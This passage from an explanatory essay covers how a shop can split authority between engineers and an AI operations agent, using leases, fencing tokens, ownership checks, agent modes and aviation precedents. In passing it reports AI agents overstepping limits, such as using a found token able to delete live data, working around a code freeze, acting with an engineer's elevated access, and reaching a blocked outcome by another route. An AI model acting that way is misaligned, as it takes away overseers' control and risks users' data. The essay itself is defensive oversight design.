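The analyst can list effects, such as "Region B's database is offline," instead of commands. The grid stays the same size, but the design rules become harder to enforce because an agent can cause the same effect in several ways. If a rule blocks only the usual shutdown command, the agent can still take the database offline by filling the disk. To enforce the rule, designers must either give the agent a login that permits none of these methods or limit it to a small set of tools that software checks. Limiting the tools also restores the short list of actions,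 but the agent may then be unable to repair an unfamiliar fault.

The diagram also has to show the permissions the agent actually has. At PocketOS, nobody would have drawn an arrow from a coding agent in the test system to the live database, because nobody knew the token the agent found could delete data. The analyst could have discovered this by testing what every login and token within the agent's reach allowed, but not by reading the company's policies.

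### When the model changes

The AI model's supplier may update it every few months, and the agent may then act differently under the same instructions. This affects some parts of the analysis more than others. The grid and the orderings stay valid as long as the agent's tools and permissions don't change, because customers in a region without a database can't place orders whichever model the agent uses.

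The causes, however, depend on how the agent makes decisions. If the analyst dismissed a cause because the agent always read the incident ticket before acting, that reasoning may not hold for the next model. A rule that software enforces on both the engineer and the agent should survive an update, but a rule that relies on the agent's habits or written instructions needs a new test after each one. Carlucci and colleagues list a separate hazard, which is that safeguards may not match what the current model can do or how independently it acts.

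People's habits also change, more gradually, and approval fatigue can set in even if nothing in the diagram has changed. Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, FRAM, to look for dangers that build up through ordinary variation in how people work. Analysts can't observe that variation before deployment, so somebody has to compare their assumptions with actual practice afterwards.

### Does the analysis prevent accidents?

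Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, there had been an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is better evidence than finding more causes, because it shows that the method can find one that mattered. But Leveson created STPA, and the comparisons cover only what analysts found on paper, not whether organisations using the method have fewer accidents.

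Thomas's results also suggest that earlier analyses were incomplete. He reports that in every trial over eight years, including trials at Google and Qualcomm, his newer procedure for the fourth step found causes that people had previously overlooked. STPA analysts had already studied, or may have studied, the systems in several of these trials. Nobody knows how many causes the newer procedure still misses.

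The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Thomas says his procedure reduces this dependence, though it takes longer to learn.

The shop could estimate how many dangerous scenarios the analysts missed by comparing their findings. Suppose two people analyse the division of authority separately, one finding 20 dangerous scenarios and the other 15, with 10 in common. The first person found two thirds of the second's scenarios. If they also found two thirds of all dangerous scenarios, the total is about 30. Together the two found 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to have found the obvious ones.

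## How can software make clear who may act?

Hazard analysts will write rules for the shop such as "whoever acts on region B reserves it first." The shop's managers can put that rule into the agent's instructions, or they can change the routing software and the databases to reject commands from anyone who hasn't reserved the region. A written instruction takes away only the agent's authority, as Jason Lemkin's freeze at Replit did. If the database rejects the command, the agent loses the permission too, and the rule holds even if the instruction dropped out of the agent's context, never arrived or carried too little weight. The database also enforces the rule on the engineer, who has probably never read the agent's instructions.

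### Locks and tags

Factories have the same choice when a mechanic repairs a machine, because a colleague who doesn't know about the repair may switch it on. The mechanic can hang a tag on the switch asking people to leave it alone, or padlock the switch in the off position and keep the key. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), a US workplace safety rule, covers both. According to the trade magazine ISHN, employers must use locks on equipment that can take them, unless tags protect workers equally well. New or overhauled equipment must be able to take a lock. According to a supplier's guide, AccuformNMC's *Lockout Tagout FAQs*, locks are preferable because a tag only warns people and is easier to remove.

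A typed instruction to an agent is like a warning tag on a switch, which works only if someone reads it. A padlock stops even a colleague who has read nothing, and anyone who comes to the switch can see it. Stogner's *Summary of the 1910.147 Standard* lists requirements that the devices be identifiable and standardised, and that employers use them for nothing else. Software can copy this by showing who has reserved region B, since when and why, on every screen where somebody can change it. The consoles on the USS John S. McCain did show which station was in control, but nobody noticed. A display helps most when a refused command makes people look at it.

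The padlock stops everybody because it sits on the switch that feeds the machine, whereas a software lock can be bypassed if the database has other ways in. Unlike a software lock that expires, the padlock also stays on until somebody removes it. That is right for a mechanic with an arm in the machine, but if a program crashed while holding such a lock, it would keep blocking everyone else.

Requiring a lock for every action would be a mistake. The factory rule covers servicing and maintenance but not normal production (OSHA, 2019). In the shop, taking a database offline should require a lock, but reading a log should not.

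### Leases and numbered tokens

When the holder of a lock crashes, the usual remedy is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a problem that leases create. A program stalls while holding a lease, the lease expires, and a second program takes it. The first program then resumes and finishes what it was doing without detecting that it has lost the lease. Kleppmann reports that the database HBase once had this fault.

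Checking the lease just before each command doesn't solve the problem, because the program can stall between the check and the command, or the network can delay the command. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software host GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Programs normally stall for much less time, but an AI agent may wait minutes for a reply from its model, so its commands are more likely to arrive late.

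His remedy is to give each new leaseholder a higher number than the last, called a fencing token, which the holder sends with every command. The database stores the highest number it has received and rejects any command with a lower one. Suppose the shop's leases last five minutes and the agent renews its lease every minute.

| Time | Event | Highest token the database has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 21:10 | The agent takes the lease on the order table and gets token 40 | 40 |
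| 21:12 | The agent renews the lease, then stalls while waiting for its model | 40 |
| 21:17 | The lease expires | 40 |
| 21:18 | The engineer takes the lease and gets token 41 | 41 |
| 21:20 | She repairs the table by hand | 41 |
| 21:21 | The agent wakes up and sends a command to delete old orders, with token 40; the database refuses it | 41 |

The 21:18 row matters because the database can refuse token 40 only after it has received 41. If it first received 41 with the engineer's repair at 21:20, it would still accept a command from the agent at 21:19, after she had read the table but before she changed it. The software should therefore send the new token to the database as soon as she takes the lease, and let her start only after the database has recorded it.

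Tokens prevent overlaps on whatever the lease covers. They also mean that one step of a handoff, the release, no longer depends on the old holder, because a script the agent started an hour ago fails as soon as it tries to write. Tokens help with mode confusion too. If the engineer's own lease expires during a phone call and the agent takes over with token 42, her next command fails with a message naming the table's current holder. The engineer whose paused agent resumed on a timer got no such signal.

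Refusing the agent's command does not undo its half-finished work. If the agent stalled while moving orders, some are in the old table and some in the new one, so the engineer still needs a handoff note. An expired lease also creates a gap in which nobody holds the order table, as happened from 21:17 to 21:18, so the expiry should raise an alarm as well as free the table.

The length of the lease is a compromise. With a five-minute lease renewed every minute, a crashed agent blocks everybody else for another four to five minutes. A one-minute lease would free the table sooner, but an agent that waits 90 seconds for its model would lose the lease while still working. A small separate program could renew the lease while the agent waits, but it might keep renewing for an agent stuck in a loop. Renewing only while the agent makes measurable progress, such as finishing batches of orders, would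 be better.

Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent duplicate work from locks that protect correctness. A simple lock is good enough for the server count, because if it fails, the shop pays for four extra servers for a while. The lock on the order table needs more care, because orders may disappear if it fails.

A token protects a system only if that system checks it. Kleppmann says the storage system has to take an active part in this, and *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, from the software company Hazelcast, says every component has to take part. If the shop's database can't compare tokens, the shop can put a gateway in front of it, a program that checks each command and passes on the valid ones. This works if only the gateway has the database password, because a stray access token like the one at PocketOS would let commands bypass the gateway.

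### Who owns each setting

A lease suits a whole database or region. Kubernetes can record an owner for each individual setting. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how a person or program submits, under a name, only the settings it will manage, and Kubernetes records which name manages each one. If somebody applies a different value to a setting that another name manages, the request fails with a conflict error.

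Suppose the engineer has reduced a service from ten copies to four by hand, and the agent then applies a file that still sets the count to ten. Kubernetes gives the agent an error instead of restoring the ten copies, and the agent has three options. It can force the change, which sets the count to ten and takes ownership of the setting from her. It can delete the number from its file and leave the count to her. Or it can change the number in its file to four, after which both own the setting and neither can apply a different number without a conflict.

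The force option weakens this protection most. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on the objects they own and manage, since a controller might not be able to resolve a conflict. That makes sense for a program with fixed rules and nobody to ask. Strimzi, which runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, is a little more careful. It first applies a change without force and, if there is a conflict, forces the change, overwrites the other party's value and records this in the log (Strimzi, 2026). An engineer who edits one of these settings by hand will lose her change, but she can find the reason in the log. An agent built on a language model has less reason to force changes, since it can read the error, see who owns the setting and ask the owner. The shop should withhold the force option from it.

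This check has two more gaps. Only "apply" requests can fail because of an ownership conflict. An ordinary update succeeds regardless of who owns the fields, and it transfers ownership to whoever made it. Ownership also depends on the manager's name. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, records its server-side changes under the name "kubectl" unless the user chooses another. If the engineer and the agent both keep the default, Kubernetes treats them as one manager, and neither gets an error when changing the other's values.

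The same documentation gives an example of a handoff from a user, who has set the number of copies by hand, to an autoscaler. If the user deletes the number from the file before the autoscaler has written its own, Kubernetes falls back to its default of one copy. In the shop, ten copies would become one in the middle of a sale, because the user gave up the setting before the autoscaler had taken it over. The simple solution is to leave the number in the file until a conflict shows that the autoscaler has taken over. A user who doesn't want to wait can apply the number again under a temporary name, such as "handover-to-hpa", and then delete it from the main file. The temporary owner holds the value until the autoscaler writes a new one, and then Kubernetes removes the temporary owner.

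Ownership prevents overlaps and lost updates on single settings, but it doesn't prevent dangerous combinations of settings, such as the routing and the state of region B's database.

### A separate name for the agent

Leases and ownership work only if software can tell the engineer from the agent, which it can't do if the agent uses her login. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's tool for investigating and repairing faults in services on its cloud, gets its own account. Microsoft says the cloud creates a "managed identity" with each agent, and recommends giving that identity read access for investigations and write access only within a narrow scope.

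If the agent works under its own name, the company can withdraw the agent's rights during an outage without locking the engineer out. The log also shows which of them restarted the database, so the engineer doesn't have to answer for a change the agent made. A separate name doesn't by itself stop the two from making conflicting changes.

An agent with its own account may still act with a person's access. Microsoft says that when Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission it needs, it asks for temporary access to act on behalf of the user. This is sensible for a single urgent repair, but it creates the same problem as Amazon's December 2025 disruption, in which an agent reportedly worked with an engineer's elevated access. The log should then name both the agent and the person, and the access should end when the repair is done.

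### Read, propose or act

A mode is the simplest way to state an agent's authority, provided that software enforces it. Microsoft describes three modes for its Azure SRE Agent. In ReadOnly, the agent watches and takes no action. In Review, it proposes a change, such as restarting a slow service, and shows "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. In Autonomous, it makes the change immediately and reports it afterwards. Permissions are separate from modes, and the agent can act only if both allow it.

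This is close to the observe, propose and act modes of the shop's agent, but an engineer could still be wrong about which mode applies. According to Microsoft's run-mode documentation, the agent's general setting defaults to Review and applies where nobody has set anything more specific. But an incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. An engineer who opens the settings page during an outage could read "Review" while the plan that the alarm started is restarting services without asking. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in live systems, so a company following this advice has to change the default. In 2025, Microsoft described an agent that by default never changed anything in the cloud without explicit human approval, so anyone who learned the product then has an outdated understanding of it.

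Review mode also shows approval buttons only for operations on Microsoft's cloud. The agent can send emails, post to a chat or query outside data without approval, unless the company adds separate controls. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve operations, so an on-call engineer without that role may have the authority to order a restart but no working button to approve it.

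Even a read-only mode needs checking against the permissions of the agent's account. Microsoft said in documentation from July 2025 that an agent in read-only mode sometimes received an account that could change a service, solely so that it could read the configuration. In those cases, only the mode prevented the agent from making changes. A read-only account would be a stronger barrier.

Microsoft advises starting in Review mode, watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switching the kinds of action that people consistently approve to Autonomous mode. But people may be approving consistently only because of approval fatigue. Even if they read each proposal carefully, an agent that makes mistakes can have a clean record by chance. An agent that proposes a wrong restart one time in fifty has a 36 percent chance of making fifty good proposals in a row (0.98^50).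 That error rate may be acceptable for restarting a web server, but not for deleting a table.

Modes keep the agent from acting when it should only propose, and a mode that everyone can see prevents mode confusion. But modes don't determine who controls the database at a given moment. For example, an agent in Autonomous mode and an engineer can both be authorized to restart it.

### A protocol for working together

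The mechanisms described so far protect equipment, but none of them carries a question, a refusal or the reason for a handoff. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a June 2026 draft by Shahid, Suttie and Black of Brightbeam AI, proposes standard messages for all three.

In CHAP, people and agents join a shared workspace and send their messages through a program called the coordinator. It checks that the sender is a member, that the sender's role allows the request, and that the request fits the workspace's policy and current mode. It then updates the state of the task and adds the message to a permanent log in a single step, so no task can pass from one participant to another without a log entry. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, a person reviews every result, and in production mode, what needs review depends on the workspace's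 policy. Agents' names can include their version, which helps when a supplier replaces the model.

For a handoff, the holder proposes the transfer with a note on each task, the receiver accepts, and the coordinator reassigns the tasks. In one illustration, a customer-support team in the Asia-Pacific region hands three tickets to colleagues in Europe. In the note on one ticket, the team warns them not to approve the agent's draft because it quotes the previous day's shipping policy. The handoff message covers the offer, the transfer of state and the acceptance, but only part of the release, because a new log entry doesn't stop a script that is still running.

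A "whisper" is a short question with a fixed list of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies. In another example, an agent asks a personnel department whether parental leave works the same way for adoption, and if nobody replies, the case is treated individually. The deadline raises the problem of how long an agent should wait, and the default determines what the agent may do when nobody answers. If the shop's agent asks "restart the database or leave it?" with "restart" as the default, it has permission to restart whenever the engineer misses the message. "Queue new customers and call a colleague" is a safer default because it is easy to reverse.

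Agents can also abstain by sending a message that gives a reason, such as too little evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on their authority. The coordinator then passes the task to a person or a group. Without this message, an agent that has decided not to touch the standby database looks the same as one that has crashed or is still thinking. CHAP removes this ambiguity only if the agent recognises that it should leave the task, which the Australian repair bot did not always do.

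The coordinator controls messages but not access to the database, so an agent with a database login could bypass it. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP doesn't secure outside tools and can't stop a person from approving something unread. CHAP also assigns tasks, but its standard task record doesn't reserve the equipment that a task will touch. The agent could be properly assigned "restore payments" and the engineer "repair region B", and the two tasks could still interfere with each other.

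If a network fault splits the workspace and a copy of the coordinator runs on each side, both copies can accept messages, and one may record that the engineer has the database while the other gives it to the agent. Comparing the logs afterwards reveals the conflict, but people have to resolve it. Shahid and colleagues advise anyone who needs continuity either to run a single logical coordinator with backups or to let each party keep its own log and compare them later. The single coordinator is the better choice for the shop, and it should run somewhere that an outage at the shop won't affect.

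Two software versions of CHAP, written in different programming languages, implement all 39 of its operations and pass the same set of tests. The tests show that the software handles messages as the draft specifies, but they don't measure whether teams using it drop fewer tasks or have fewer collisions. Shahid and colleagues say that trials across different kinds of work still need to be done, and they want an independent team to build a third version. The illustrations, including the one at three in the morning, are hypothetical scenarios.

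### A framework for planning the division

The *Human-AI Integration Framework* (HAIF; Bara, 2026) sets out rules that a team applies when it plans its work, typically every two weeks. Each piece of work that involves AI has a named human owner, and the team keeps a register of what it has delegated, on what terms and with what results. An agent can have one of four levels of autonomy for each kind of task. At the first level, it assists a person; at the second, a person reviews everything it produces; at the third, people check samples; and at the fourth, it works alone within set limits and people look at the exceptions.

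The level depends on how well defined the task is, how easily somebody can check the result, how much harm an error would do, and how the agent has done on that kind of task. In the shop, adding servers is well defined and easy to check, and a mistake would do little harm, so an agent with a long, good record could reach the fourth level. Restarting the database may be just as well defined, but if an error counts as high-consequence, the framework caps the task at the second level no matter how good the agent's record is. The framework excludes AI altogether from high-consequence tasks that are poorly defined or whose results are hard to check.

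Bara makes promotion deliberately slow, recommending at least three planning cycles before an agent leaves the first level, five before it leaves the second and eight before it leaves the third. With two-week cycles, an agent would need at least 32 weeks to reach the fourth level. This is stricter than Microsoft's two to four weeks, and perhaps too strict. If the agent must requalify whenever its supplier replaces the model, it may never reach the fourth level. But promoting it on an older model's record would mean relying on evidence about a different system. Demotion takes effect immediately, and any team member can trigger it without asking permission.

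Bara also offers a partial remedy for routine approvals. Teams with mature processes can plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. If the shop plants ten bad restart proposals in a month and the engineers approve seven of them, their approvals are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Somebody has to make sure an approved fake doesn't run, and Bara expects teams under pressure to drop planted-error checks first.

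Many organisations have not decided who deals with an agent that misbehaves, and requiring a named owner addresses that gap. But the rule could also put someone's name on work they had no time to look at. Bara warns against this and says that an owner needs the time, skill and authority to reject the work.

HAIF differs from CHAP in what it can do once an outage begins. Software could use HAIF's register to determine that the agent may add servers alone but must propose a restart. HAIF itself doesn't block actions or specify who has region B at 21:14. Bara acknowledges that HAIF treats AI work as separate pieces that one party delegates and another checks, and that it doesn't yet fit continuous joint work. A peer arrangement in an outage is that kind of work. No team has tested HAIF in the field, and Bara describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates.

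### The sale evening again

Suppose the shop has put a gateway in front of its routing and databases, so that humans and agents can change them only through it. Anyone's first command on a region automatically takes the lease. Each service has an owner for its server count, and the agent works under its own name and can't force a change. Under the modes set in the register, the agent may set the server count and move customers on its own, but it has to propose anything that restarts a database. The modes and current leases appear at the top of the engineer's screen.

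| Time | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | The engineer cuts the server count from sixty to forty to relieve region A's database. The agent applies its own target of ninety and gets a conflict error with her name in it. It drops that step and tells her why it wanted more. | Two controllers pulling the count in opposite directions |
| 21:14:00 | The agent takes the lease on region B, with token 52, and starts to move the customers there. | |
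| 21:14:05 | The engineer tries to take region B's database offline for repair. The gateway refuses and shows that the agent is moving customers into the region. She postpones the repair. | The shop going down through two actions that are safe separately |
| 21:20 | The agent proposes restarting region A's database and sends her the question, with "leave it and call a colleague" as the default. She approves after forty seconds. | A restart that nobody agreed to, or an endless wait |
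| 21:40 | The agent has used 80 percent of its budget. It offers her region B with a note that copying from region A is off. She accepts and gets token 53. | Copying that stays off because nobody knows about it |
| 21:45 | A script that the agent started at 21:30 tries to change region B's routing with token 52. The gateway refuses. | The old holder's work continuing after the handoff |

The evening goes better than the first one, but the mechanisms depend on the shop foreseeing what to lock. The agent could have moved so many customers at once that their connections overwhelmed region B's database. The locks would not have prevented this, because the agent properly held the region. The gateway also controls only actions that go through it. A colleague with an old administrator's password can restart the database directly, and neither the engineer nor the agent will see a lease or a log entry.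 The shop has to find and cancel such passwords before the outage.

The gateway is also a new part that can fail. If it goes down at the same time as the shop, nobody can take a lease, and the databases will reject the repair needed to restore service. The shop therefore needs a sealed emergency bypass, which the engineers should practise using.

A forgotten lock would cause the most trouble. At 23:00 the engineer goes to bed holding the lease on region A's database, and her laptop keeps renewing it. At 02:00 the database starts to run out of disk space. The agent detects this and could free some space, but the gateway refuses its command, as the shop intended. The software should have asked the engineer at midnight whether she still needed the lease, instead of letting her laptop renew it for three hours without a keystroke. If she doesn't answer, the software can't determine whether she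 left a half-finished repair that a new command would ruin. The agent calls her, then a colleague, and somebody has to decide who may break the lock.

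## Who should have the last word, and who answers for the result?

Whoever is allowed to break the engineer's lock at 02:00 has final authority over the database that night. The shop's managers could decide who that is with one line in the gateway's settings, but people who design and regulate automated systems have disagreed for decades about what that setting should be.

### Four answers

Charles Billings, who studied aviation safety at NASA, argued in *Aviation Automation* (1997) that the pilot must be in command because the pilot answers for the safety of the flight. Pilots can't command without being involved, and they can't be involved unless the aircraft keeps them informed. Billings therefore wanted automation that pilots could predict and monitor, with pilot and machine each having information about the other's intent. He called this human-centred automation. His argument doesn't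 depend on pilots always deciding better than machines. Under his principle, the agent would keep calling people at 02:00 and leave the lock alone until one of them decided.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override it, reverse its output or stop it, but doesn't require them to make every decision.

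The best practical support for Billings's position is the way pilots handle unforeseen faults. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of serious incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent of them, and in over 45 percent of those cases the crew had no checklist for the malfunction. But the study includes only rescues, not incidents that pilots made worse. And unlike the automation in those cockpits, an agent built on a language model can improvise.

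One argument for giving a machine the last word on a narrow matter is that the human may be unable to decide, as when a pilot loses consciousness. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored terrain map. Just before it would be too late to pull away, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Its designers required it first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and only third to prevent collisions. Similarly, the shop's agent could act on the locked database only when waiting any longer would make the damage certain, and only with one tested action.

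Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies human-machine systems at the University of Tsukuba, argues that authority should pass between human and machine as the situation changes. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003) he discusses an engine failure during take-off, when the crew has a second or two to choose between stopping and continuing. He found through mathematical analysis that neither the pilot nor the machine should always make that decision. Suppose the shop's agent picks the right repair 80 percent of the time. The engineer picks it 50 percent of the time after reading for one minute, 75 percent after five minutes and 90 percent after fifteen. The agent should decide if the disk will be full in five minutes, but the engineer should decide if it will be full in fifteen.

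But somebody has to judge how much time is left, and whoever does so effectively has the last word. If the agent estimates that five minutes are left, it gives itself the decision. The engineer may also fail to notice that authority has shifted, just as the pilots Sarter and Woods studied missed mode changes in their cockpit automation.

Others want to avoid peer arrangements. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should stop modelling computers on teammates and build powerful tools that people direct. The consultant Jason Bloomberg goes further in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026). He wants people to keep superior agency over AI agents at all times, and he thinks agents should never make decisions that directly affect the business. Google's rule that only the operations team changes a system during an incident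 has a similar purpose, although it ranks people above other people rather than above AI agents. With a clear hierarchy, the shop would always have somebody in charge of the incident, and that person would decide about the lock at 02:00.

Annett and Giordano (2026) try to combine hierarchy with adaptation in *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military AI. In their approach, human judgement always defines command authority, while the machine's autonomy varies with the mission and the risk. High-risk situations call for deeper human involvement, and urgent ones allow more autonomy with safeguards. A database about to fail during a sale is both risky and urgent, and the essay gives no rule for such cases.

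### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two stations while his colleague rested. The visual collision warning on his screen and the main telephone lines were out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

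Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb. TCAS units on two converging aircraft exchange data and choose opposite directions, so the Boeing's unit told its crew to descend. One of the men in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew had already started down and the controller repeated his order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first order, killing all 71 people on board.

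The captain of each aircraft had final authority, so a person already had the last word. That didn't help the Tupolev's crew, who had two sources of advice and no clear way to rank them. TCAS didn't take the controller's order into account, and he didn't know what it had advised. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The problem had already come up in Japan in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed a controller's order to descend and disregarded TCAS's advice to climb.

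In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Until then, the controller isn't responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre.

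The controller therefore loses authority and responsibility together when he hears one report, and regains both when he hears another. The pilot still flies the aircraft, but for about half a minute the machine has priority over the controller, under a rule that everyone has learned beforehand.

The rule that the machine's advice takes priority doesn't carry over to AI agents. TCAS measures the other aircraft directly, gives only vertical advice and coordinates it with the other unit. An agent that recommends a repair has none of these advantages over a colleague who recommends a different one. But the engineer in the shop could easily face the Tupolev crew's situation, with the agent telling her to move customers to region B and the platform team telling her by phone to leave them where they are. The shop can decide in advance whose advice takes priority on which matters, and show each adviser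 what the other has said.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the same surface that the autopilot moved at Nagoya. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight was wrong by about twenty degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with a switch on his control wheel, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157. Its crew cut the power to the stabiliser's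 motor, which was the right procedure, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Formally, the pilots had the last word, because two switches could disable the software for the rest of the flight. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and it had assumed a crew would recognise the malfunction and respond within about four seconds. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight met the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned of the remedy. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the stabiliser from moving automatically in the opposite direction, but Boeing bypassed that protection for MCAS.

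When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in 2020, it required MCAS, the automated system that pushes the nose down, to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never to push harder than the pilots can counter with the column. Neogi and colleagues report that authorities also asked two standards committees to bring human reactions into safety assessment. In 2025 the industry still had no agreed document on how to check a designer's assumptions about what a crew will do. Letting an AI agent act alone "unless the engineer intervenes" relies on the same kind of assumption, usually with less testing.

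### What Auto-GCAS has and an AI agent lacks

In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto-GCAS, the jet's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, pulled the aircraft out, and he came round in time to take over at about 4,400 feet. By the early 2020s the US military credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Such collisions with the ground had earlier accounted for about three quarters of F-16 pilots' deaths, by the Air Force's figures. The number of rescues comes from people who wanted the system to succeed, and it doesn't measure how often the system interfered when it shouldn't have. But the Arizona pilot was unconscious in a dive and would almost certainly have crashed without it.

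| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | A general AI agent on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep the aircraft from hitting the ground | Make steep manoeuvres feel as they did on older 737s | "Restore the service", or similar |
| What starts it | Projected path compared with a terrain map | One sensor | Alarms, logs and text, which it has to interpret |
| What it may do | One short manoeuvre | One movement, repeated without limit | Whatever its login allows |
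| Does the person ever want the opposite? | Almost never | Yes, when the sensor is wrong | Yes, during a deliberate shutdown |
| Evidence beforehand | Decades of development, with extensive flight tests | Tests that assumed a quick response from the crew | Often a few weeks of proposals, with a model that its supplier may replace |

The row on whether the human might want the opposite outcome matters most. No pilot in normal flight wants to hit the ground, so Auto-GCAS can override one without knowing their plans. An engineer often wants a database offline, so an agent has to know why it stopped before restarting it. Better models may guess the engineer's reasons more accurately, but a guess is a weaker basis for an override than a fact that holds for every pilot in normal flight.

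The shop can still build a small envelope modeled on Auto-GCAS. Suppose the locked database has 40 gigabytes of free disk space at 02:00 and is using one gigabyte a minute. Attaching more space takes three minutes, and the shop wants ten minutes to spare in case the first attempt fails. The agent can therefore spend 27 minutes calling people. If nobody has answered by 02:27, the gateway lets it attach more space once, despite the lock. Adding space doesn't change any tables, so it shouldn't ruin a half-finished repair, and at worst the shop pays for storage it doesn't need. Deleting old files to make room would not qualify, because the engineer might be using them.

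An ordinary program could do all of this, which is an advantage because the shop can test such a program exhaustively and the supplier of the AI model can't change it. The agent's skill is more useful earlier in the night, when it can find out what is filling the disk and tell whoever answers the phone.

### Matching responsibility to control

The lock also raises the question of who answers for the database while the engineer sleeps. In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, who worked on highly automated cars, consider control, or actual influence over what happens, alongside ability, authority and responsibility. Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives the controller a reason to exercise it. All four should match for each controller. Authority shouldn't exceed ability, responsibility shouldn't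 exceed either, and nobody should exercise control without the authority for it.

| At 02:00 | Ability | Authority | Control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, asleep | None until she wakes | Full, because she holds the lock | None | Full |
| Agent | Can attach disk space | None | None | None, because it can't answer for anything |
| Colleague | Can repair the database after reading the notes | None until the rules let him break the lock | None | None |

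The engineer's row breaks the conditions because her authority and responsibility both exceed what she can do while asleep. Nobody else has the authority to act. If the lock passes to her colleague when she doesn't answer and he accepts it, his row becomes consistent. Her responsibility should shrink at the same moment, as the controller's does when a pilot follows TCAS. She is still responsible for having gone to bed with the lock, but not for what he does with it.

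Authority also has to shift when ability changes. In the cars Flemisch and colleagues describe, ability can change within seconds, as when a driver becomes drowsy. A rota drawn up on Monday can record when the engineer is likely to be asleep, but not how recently she worked on the database.

The conditions can never all hold for the agent. It can have ability, authority and control, but it can't answer for the result, so a person who didn't perform the action has to be responsible for it. Neogi and colleagues would call that a mismatch. The shop can't remove it but can choose whom it falls on. If a manager allowed the agent to restart web servers on its own, the manager controlled that decision, had time to think about it, and is in a better position to answer for a bad restart than an engineer who was reading the alarm when it happened.

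In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what happens when organisations don't make that choice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person near an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on what the machinery showed them or how their jobs had changed.

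Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators concluded that she would probably have avoided the collision if she had been watching the road. They also found that Uber had inadequate safety procedures. The company had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving, and it had recently gone from two people in each car to one. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a clear duty, a brake pedal and a view of the road, which is more than many engineers will have when an agent acts. Her case still resembles a crumple zone in one respect, because prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had arranged for her to watch alone for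 hours.

In the Überlingen case, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company in 2007 and acquitted four other employees. The company had tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night. So courts and investigators can look beyond the last person to touch the controls if the record shows who made the earlier decisions. In the shop, that record would have to include who set the agent's mode, who gave it its login and who decided how many people were on call.

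### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

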